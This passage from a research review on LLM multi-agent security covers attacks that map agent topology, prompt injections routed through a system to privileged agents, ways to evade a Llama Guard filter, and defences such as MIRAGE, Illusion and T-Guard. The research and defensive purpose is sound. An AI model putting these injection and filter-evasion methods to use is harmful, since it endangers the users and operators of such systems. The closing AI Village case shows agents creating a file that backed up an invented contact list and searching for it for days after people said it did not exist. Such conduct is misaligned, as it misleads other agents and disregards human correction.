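For example, if a system has ten links and an attacker lists nine, eight of them correct, the attacker scores 16/19, or 0.84, where a perfect map scores 1.

The researchers used GPT-4o agents in three frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL) and built five topologies in each: a chain (agents pass work along a line), a tree (a hierarchy), a star (a central hub), a ring (a closed loop) and a mesh (many redundant links). The attacker's map had an average F1 of 0.944 for agents and 0.939 for links, giving a combined score of 0.941. Chains were the easiest to recover, with a perfect score on LangManus. The lowest combined score was 0.897, for a star on Magentic-One. These scores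 depend partly on another language model, which decides whether an agent on the attacker's map matches a real one with a slightly different name.

A developer can try to block questions about the agents' identities. When Xiong and colleagues tested a filter that rejects such requests, the earlier MASLEAK attack's accuracy fell almost to zero. Two other attacks avoid the filter because they infer the links between agents from what the agents write about their task.

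Wu and colleagues' attack infers which agents communicate by comparing their outputs. An agent that has read another's work tends to write something similar. But the outputs of agents that run the same model on the same task are also similar, even if the agents never communicate. The attacker therefore trains a neural network to separate the content that all the agents share from the rest, and compares only the rest. The attacker then infers the direction of each link from the order in which the outputs appear.

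Wu and colleagues measured their attack by AUC, the probability that a linked pair of agents gets a higher similarity score than an unlinked pair. Random guessing would give 0.5. Their attack averaged 0.87 across 12 combinations of task and design method. Without the step that removes shared content, it scored 0.51 to 0.63. GPT-5 scored between 0.44 and 0.70 when asked to infer the links directly.

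The highest scores, 0.98 and 0.99, came from two sets of maths problems on systems that averaged 3.1 agents and 3.1 links. Three agents that pass work in one direction can have at most three links, so an attacker who guessed that every agent sends its work to every later one would have been right almost every time. The scores of 0.76 to 0.90 on larger systems are better evidence that the method works.

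WebWeaver, an attack by Xiong and colleagues, has more requirements: the attacker must control one agent, know which agents take part, and have labelled conversations from a separate system of its own. The attacker trains a classifier on these conversations so that the controlled agent can recognise its neighbours by their messages. It then finds the remaining connections in one of two ways. In the active mode, the controlled agent gets its neighbours to forward their own conversations and pass the request on, until no new agents turn up. In the passive mode, it sends no requests, and a model trained on other topologies predicts the links it can't see.

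The active mode achieved an F1 score of 0.87 for identifying links on commonsense questions and 0.98 to 1.00 on three other sets of tasks. The passive mode scored 0.79 to 0.82. The active mode needed 39 to 54 seconds of preparation and 13 to 36 seconds during the attack. The passive mode needed 15 to 35 seconds of preparation and added no work for the target system.

The active mode is easier to stop, however. When the other agents screened messages with Llama Guard, a safety filter, a fixed request scored 0.56 to 0.69, lower than the passive mode, which makes no requests. Optimising the request against a stand-in model raised the score to between 0.72 and 1.00.

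### What a map of the system is worth

An insider benefits from knowing its position in the group, since Ju and colleagues' insider was highly effective at the centre of a star-shaped network but ineffective at its edge. An outsider needs to know how the agents are connected because it often has to reach the powerful ones through others. The agents it can reach directly, such as one that reads web pages, usually can't do much harm, while those that can run commands or delete files often take input only from other agents.

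Liang and colleagues use two earlier attacks to illustrate the problem. Both worked 37% to 77% of the time on single agents, but neither got a multi-agent system to carry out a harmful action. In one case, the attack fooled the web-browsing agent, but the instruction did not reach the other agents.

Their own attack plants text in a web page or file that an exposed agent will read. The attacker uses its map to choose a route from that agent to a privileged one, and adapts the text to the role of each agent along the way. The goal is either a harmless diversion, such as inspecting an unrelated file, or a harmful action, such as deleting a file. The attack succeeded between 40% and 78% of the time across all frameworks, topologies and models.

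To measure how much the map contributes, the researchers ran an ablation, testing the attack with parts removed. One version had no map and spread its instruction from the exposed agent to any others it could reach. Another kept the map but took the shortest route to the privileged agent instead of planning one. The table shows the success rates for GPT-4o agents on Magentic-One, with harmless diversions first and harmful actions second.

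| Topology | Map and planned route | Map and shortest route | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 58% / 46% | 58% / 46% | 18% / 6% |
| Chain | 50% / 42% | 50% / 42% | 16% / 4% |
| Star | 56% / 54% | 30% / 34% | 18% / 6% |
| Mesh | 48% / 44% | 30% / 14% | 16% / 2% |
| Ring | 50% / 46% | 50% / 46% | 16% / 6% |

In the tree, removing the attacker's map lowered both success rates by 40 percentage points. Across the five topologies, the drop was 32 to 40 points for harmless diversions and 38 to 48 points for harmful actions. Each configuration had 50 runs, so chance can't explain gaps this large. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same tree, success fell even more, from 72% to 22% for diversions and from 68% to zero for harmful actions. Some other drops were smaller, such as the one from 60% to 42% for diversions with DeepSeek-R1 agents in a tree on OWL.

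This comparison is the clearest measurement so far of what structural knowledge adds to an attack, but it probably overstates the benefit. The attacker without a map also used a cruder method, broadcasting its instruction instead of adapting it to each agent. It also lacked information about the agents' roles, because the same questioning reveals both roles and links. An uninformed attacker might do better by guessing a common topology and typical roles, then planning a route as if the guess were correct. Comparing this attack with the informed one would isolate the value of an accurate map.

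The middle column of the table shows that the benefit of a map also depends on how the attacker uses it. Trees, chains and rings offer few sensible routes, so planning a route doesn't help. In the mesh, using the map to take the shortest route improved on broadcasting by 14 points for diversions and 12 for harmful actions. Using it to plan a route improved on broadcasting by 32 and 42 points, respectively.

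The planned route through the mesh took six steps instead of three. The planner estimates how strongly the attack will influence each agent and adds up these estimates along the route, giving less weight to later agents. Adding them up favours routes through more agents. Liang and colleagues argue that a longer route can work better because influence builds up over repeated exchanges.

In these tests, the attacker used the map it had reconstructed, including any errors. An F1 a little above 0.9 was evidently accurate enough for planning.

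Liang and colleagues also attacked two open-source applications that they had installed on their own computers. GPT-Researcher has eight agents that prepare research reports, and TradingAgents has 12 that recommend whether to buy or sell a stock. The attack succeeded in nine of ten scenarios against GPT-Researcher and eight of ten against TradingAgents. In TradingAgents, the goal was usually to distort the analysis or the final recommendation.

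The 85% success rate is per scenario, and the attacker could revise its text up to ten times in each one. Successful attacks took four rounds on average. If the three failures used all ten rounds, the attacker tried about 98 versions to get 17 successes, so roughly one version in six worked. An attacker who could not see whether each version had worked would succeed in fewer than 85% of scenarios.

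The failures had more to do with the applications' design than with any lack of knowledge. In two scenarios, the planted content ended up in a saved file that no agent read again. In the third, the agents received mostly numerical market data, which left little room for text.

### Hiding the topology

A developer might try to hide a system's structure if knowing it helps attackers this much. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, propose a defence called MIRAGE that shows outsiders a false structure. The agents still work through their real links, but MIRAGE rewrites their outputs before outsiders see them.

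MIRAGE first designs a plausible false topology with the same agents. If E is the set of real links and F the set of false ones, the difference between the two topologies is:

D = 1 − |E ∩ F| / |E ∪ F|

D is 0 if the real and false topologies are identical and 1 if they have no links in common. The developer sets a minimum value for D. A language model then adds material to the visible outputs to suggest links that don't exist, and paraphrases the outputs to remove signs of real links that are missing from the false topology.

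The next table shows how well Wu and colleagues' attack inferred the links between agents in systems built with one design method. The first column comes from their experiments and the others from He and colleagues, who also tested two simple defences against malicious instructions. One warns the agents to ignore such instructions, and the other marks off the user's input from the rest of the prompt. All figures are AUC, so 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance.

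| Task | No defence | Warning | Marked-off input | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Maths (SVAMP) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Programming | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

MIRAGE removes over half of the attacker's advantage over guessing on the maths problems, but less than a third on programming. The attacker still does better than chance on every task. The defence also requires extra computation, because a model must write a passage for each false link and several paraphrases of each agent's output. He and colleagues report only minor losses of accuracy on the agents' tasks, though the loss grows as the false topology differs more from the real one.

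MIRAGE assumes that the developer can rewrite everything the attacker reads. Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusion* that this assumption fails if the original messages leak, for example from an agent's memory. It would also fail against an attacker like WebWeaver's, which controls an agent and reads its real messages.

The Illusion defence sends extra messages between agents that would not normally communicate, so even a genuine transcript is misleading about which agents are connected. These messages could disrupt the work of the agents that read them, so Illusion tests candidate messages in advance and keeps those that change the receiver's response least.

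Illusion reduced the F1 of Wu and colleagues' attack from over 0.87 to 0.62. Adding three false links used about 1,000 extra tokens. Adding three more used another 1,000, but the further drop in F1 was only about half as large. An attacker that suspected the defence and tried to discard the fake messages first had an even lower F1, about 0.5, because it also discarded many genuine ones.

Cheung and colleagues checked the effect on the system's own accuracy in 18 combinations of model, topology and task. In 16, they ruled out a loss greater than five percentage points. In the other two, which both used difficult science questions and a star topology, accuracy fell by about two points, and they could not rule out a loss greater than five.

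A map with a lower F1 can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose an attacker finds all four links of a five-agent chain but also lists three false ones. Its F1 is 8/11, or 0.73. It might waste some attempts on routes that don't lead anywhere, but an attacker with ten tries could spare them. He et al. and Cheung et al. measure how accurate the attacker's map is, but it would be better to test whether attacks based on that map fail more often.

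Liang and colleagues' ablation gives a rough upper limit on what concealing the topology could achieve. Perfect concealment would leave attackers with the success rates in the "no map" column, which average 12% over the two kinds of action in the tree. T-Guard, a prototype defence from the same researchers, checks whether the agents that read outside material report it accurately, estimates how far any contamination could spread, and restricts what untrustworthy agents may do. In the same tree, it reduced the average success rate from 52% to 4.9%, although the attacker still had its map of the topology.

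## What to assume about attackers of deployed agent systems

A developer can't prepare a group of agents for every possible attacker, so the first step is to write down which attackers the system has to withstand. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability (what the attacker can send, change or control), as well as how much money and time the attacker will spend and how much risk of getting caught they will accept. For example, a threat model might describe a customer who wants a fraudulent refund, doesn't know which models handle refunds, can submit ten requests a day and will spend at most $500.

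### What current guidance assumes

In the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other features, but not by cost. They concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but they study fully informed attackers to test systems and defences against the worst case, including an attacker who knows what defences are in place. They describe black-box attacks as the most practical because these need only the interface that ordinary users have. They deliberately do not address how organisations should act on this evidence when deciding whether and how to use AI.

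The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP, 2025) identifies the most critical risks for agents that plan and act. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, released it in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts. A developer who uses such a list still has to decide who might exploit each risk and what that person would know.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends "realistic threat modelling" and points developers to OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It also warns that someone who eavesdrops on messages between agents may learn how the system works, and that one compromised agent can exploit a consensus mechanism. It advises using agents only for low-risk tasks.

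In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern them all, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The same agent may need a different threat model in each setting. A supplier's agent is an outsider to a company's internal system, but in a shared marketplace it exchanges messages with the company's agents and can keep transcripts of them.

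More official guidance is coming. In January 2026, NIST's centre for AI standards (CAISI, 2026) asked for information on how to measure and improve the security of agent systems. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative will also support research on agent security and identity.

In their benchmark *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) test groups of four agents with 300 attacks in five fields, including finance and healthcare. They assume the attacker knows each agent's role and tools but not its model's parameters, architecture or safety training. They argue that this knowledge is enough to find a weak agent whose output will mislead the others. Attackers could plausibly know roles and tools, since outsiders have extracted both from a system's own answers.

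However, the same attacker has much greater capabilities and can plant text, add malicious tools or rewrite agents' system prompts. Anyone who can rewrite a system prompt can presumably also read it, so they are closer to an insider than to an outsider with limited knowledge. Kavathekar and colleagues also give every attacker the same knowledge, so their benchmark can't measure how much it helps an attacker to know the roles and tools.

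### What real attackers have known

Records of real attacks would help developers choose between these assumptions, but few public accounts state what the attacker knew about the agents. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's guide, mentions two attacks from 2025. In one, an attacker used a single email to extract corporate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. In the other, an attacker used a hijacked code contribution to put data-wiping instructions into Amazon's AI coding extension, which went out to nearly a million developers. Both attackers put text where an agent would act on it. The guide does not report whether either attacker knew anything about the underlying model.

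Public competitions provide more data, although the participants are volunteers and the agents work on staged tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks in one month on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some were far harder to hijack than others, and more capable models were not always more secure.

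### Whether to assume a fully informed attacker

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Security engineers have since applied this principle widely. It holds that designers should not rely on a design's secrecy, though they may still keep the design secret.

Several facts support assuming that attackers have full information about an agent system. A developer can't take back open weights once people have downloaded them. Attackers can also learn about closed systems by querying them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Other researchers used queries to recover one layer of a closed commercial model, up to certain symmetries. Employees and contractors may have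 legitimate access to prompts and logs. A system that withstood the best attack with full information would also withstand any attacker who had the same capabilities but knew less.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, though. A key is random and, unlike a model's weights, short and quick to replace. The nearest equivalent in an agent system is the credential an agent uses to prove its identity, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own. Cryptographers can also design ciphers that resist an attacker who knows everything but the key, whereas Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has comparable proofs of security for widely used machine-learning methods. If every model fails against a fully informed attacker, assuming such an attacker can't help a developer choose between models.

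It can also exaggerate the risk, because knowledge costs something. Suppose an attacker gains G from a successful attack. It succeeds with probability p₀ without a piece of information and p₁ with it, and can use the information once against each of n victims. Buying it is worthwhile only if the price k satisfies:

k < n × (p₁ − p₀) × G

If G, the gain from a successful attack, is $10,000 and there is one victim, information that raises the success rate by 5 percentage points is worth at most $500. In a debate between Qwen2 and Llama 2, an attacker who already knew Qwen2 gained about 5 points by also learning Llama 2. Information that adds 40 points, as a map of the system did in one test, is worth up to $4,000. Few attackers would steal a closed model's weights for either sum.

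This argument is weaker when there are many potential victims. If 1,000 companies use the same model in similar ways, the 5-point advantage is worth up to $500,000. If one attacker publishes what it has learned, others also get that information for free. A developer who assumes that information will stay expensive therefore has to consider who else uses the same models and software.

Another objection is that worst-case assumptions can misdirect spending. A company might pay for defences against optimised suffixes while its agents still have permission to delete files. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers who could not see the models' weights or how the agents retrieved documents. The attackers used the same methods on all 18 models to try to make each model's agent install malicious software. Direct requests compromised 17 models, and instructions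 hidden in a retrieved document compromised 15. Protecting the weights would not have stopped these attacks.

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security and rated them, on average, 4.1 out of 5 for the clarity of their threat models but 2.9 for real-world applicability. About 66% of the papers concerned manipulated inputs, such as prompt injections, and only 4.7% concerned harmful actions, such as misuse of tools. These figures suggest that a clear threat model is not necessarily realistic, though they don't isolate assumptions about what attackers know.

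Defenders of the worst-case assumption can answer that it directs money to the right defenses. If a fully informed attacker can defeat any model, the developer has to limit the damage a defeated model can do. Vassilev and colleagues describe designs that do this by giving models different permissions or letting them reach untrusted data only through a restricted interface. This argument is a good reason to assume full information when deciding what agents may do, but it does not justify using a fully informed attacker's success rate to estimate how often real attacks will succeed.

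A test that gives the attacker full information can also understate the risk. Hofer and colleagues' gradient-based attack used the victim's weights but did worse than a method that used only the victim's replies. Developers who test with full information should therefore also run attacks that don't need it.

### Cost, gain and defence for each kind of knowledge

The next table applies these considerations to each kind of knowledge. The gains are not directly comparable because they come from different experiments, described in earlier sections. "Points" are percentage points of attack success.

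| Knowledge | How an attacker gets it | Cost | Measured gain | Defence that still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Download, theft or an insider at the developer | None for open models, high for closed ones | From under 5 to 69 points in debates, depending on the agent | Strict limits on what the agent can do |
| Internal activations | Running a copy of the model | Computing time, once the attacker has the weights | A tenfold saving in practice in simulated football | Human approval of high-stakes actions |
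| Model identity | Documentation, or fingerprinting from replies | Little or nothing | No separate measurement, but it can lead to open weights | Closed weights |
| System prompts and roles | Extraction queries or access to the code | A few queries | Correct forecasts of agents' first moves rose from 29% to 59% | Permission checks outside the prompt |
| Topology | Questions to the public interface | Several rounds of queries | 32 to 48 points on Magentic-One | Restrictions on agents that misreport outside material |
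| Past transcripts | Leaked logs, eavesdropping or an insider | About 3,000 recorded debates | Planning lowered the agents' accuracy by a further 6.5 points | Adversarial training |
| Permission to query or play | An account or a copy of the program | Fees and computing time, for up to a million games | 47 and 76 points in Go, about 4 per attempt on GPT-5 | Caps on attempts and frequent updates |

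The evidence for these defences varies. Liang and colleagues tested the topology defence against an attacker that still had its map, but Ju and colleagues did not test adversarial training against an insider that had retrained. The argument for limiting permissions is simpler, since an agent that can't make payments can't make a fraudulent one, whatever the attacker knows. It could still mislead an agent that can make payments.

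The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example of what happens without those limits. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the agent's model to do this.

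### Three reviewers and a majority vote

A service that checks contracts before its customers sign them might use three agents. Each agent reads the contract and votes without seeing the others' votes, and the service approves the contract if at least two agents vote to approve it. One agent runs a public open-weight model, and the other two run closed models from different developers. The attacker wants the service to approve a contract with a harmful clause.

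Let a be the probability that the attack fools the open reviewer, and b and c the probabilities for the closed ones. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, the attack succeeds with probability:

P = ab + ac + bc − 2abc

The table uses invented probabilities to show how this changes with the attacker's position. The last column shows the result if the service required all three reviewers to approve.

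| Attacker | Open reviewer fooled | Each closed reviewer fooled | Majority approves | All three approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who doesn't know any of the models | 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Outsider who knows the open model | 90% | 10% | 17.2% | 0.9% |
| Customer who also revises the attack | 90% | 30% | 46.8% | 8.1% |
| Insider who controls the open reviewer | 100% | 30% | 51% | 9% |

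**The outsider** writes a contract that a customer will upload to the service, but never sees the service's verdict on it. If the documentation names the open model the service uses, the outsider can download that model and has incomplete information instead of none. The outsider can also pay for ordinary access to popular closed models and practice attacks on them, without knowing whether the service uses them.

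To test this attacker, the service should build attacks on the open model and on a robust closed model, then submit each one once without revising it. The robust model matters because CAISI found that attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the reverse. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, by Gray Swan, the organiser of that competition, reports that attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in it, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. The test should record each reviewer's vote, since an attack that fools only the open reviewer fails by only one vote.

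**The customer** uploads contracts, sees the verdicts and can revise a contract after each rejection. The service should therefore be tested with an attack that adapts to the verdicts within a fixed number of uploads. At a 3% chance per attempt, about the average rate in Zou and colleagues' competition, 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the service should directly measure how the chance of success changes with the number of attempts.

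It should also run the test twice, once showing the attacker only the verdict and once showing all the votes and reasons. An attacker who sees the votes can tell when they have fooled the open reviewer and then concentrate on whichever closed reviewer seems easier to fool. The difference between the two results measures how much giving customers explanations helps attackers.

**The insider** works for the service and knows the system prompts, past votes, voting rule and names of all three models. The insider doesn't have the closed models' weights unless they also work for those models' developers. So even this attacker has incomplete information in Liu and colleagues' sense, although they know far more than the outsider who has downloaded the same open model.

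Testers playing the insider should have the prompts, the logs and control of the open reviewer, so that they can measure how often they win one more vote. They should also try to bypass the reviewers, for example by changing the vote count. In another case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't on the privileged IT team.

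The service can't run a test with full information because it doesn't have the closed models' weights. It could replace the closed reviewers with open models and attack all three together, but the result would depend on how closely the replacements resemble the real reviewers.

### Using different models as a defence

The three reviewers run different models partly so that learning about one doesn't reveal the others. If all three ran the open model, an attacker could test attacks on the whole group in advance, and Liu and colleagues' attacks on pairs of identical models usually succeeded. Reid and colleagues recommend using a range of models and prompts in any group that decides by consensus.

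Different models still make many of the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. These were ordinary errors, not responses to attacks, but they suggest that the independence assumed in the reviewer example is optimistic.

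The benefit of diversity also depends on what the attacker knows. If the two closed reviewers ran the same model and always voted the same way, they would decide every majority vote, so an attack that fooled them 10% of the time would succeed 10% of the time. Using two different closed models reduces this to 2.8% if the attacker knows none of the models. But if the attacker can fool the open reviewer 90% of the time, the success rate rises to 17.2%, because the attacker then usually needs to fool only one of the closed reviewers and has two separate chances to do so.

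Requiring all three to approve would solve this problem, since the attacker would have to fool both closed reviewers as well, but it would also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good contracts, independently of the others, requiring a majority to approve rejects 0.7% of them, and requiring all three rejects 14%. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests a middle course in which several agents must approve actions of moderate consequence and a human must also approve the most serious ones.

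Diversity protects least when one member has decisive influence over the rest. If the reviewers discussed each contract before voting, a fooled reviewer could persuade the others, as Vicuna may have persuaded Llama 3. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the other agents' answers until each agent has given its own. This prevents persuasion before the vote, but it doesn't stop an attack that works on several models directly.

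Some weaknesses are common to nearly all models. Lupinacci and colleagues also tested models when another agent in the same system told them to install malicious software. All 18 could be compromised this way, including those that had resisted the same instruction from a user or a document, so replacing one of these models with another would not have removed the weakness.

A mixed group can also fail because its members rely on the same information. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.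 No attacker was involved, but one who could write to the shared files might have achieved the same result without knowing which models would read them.
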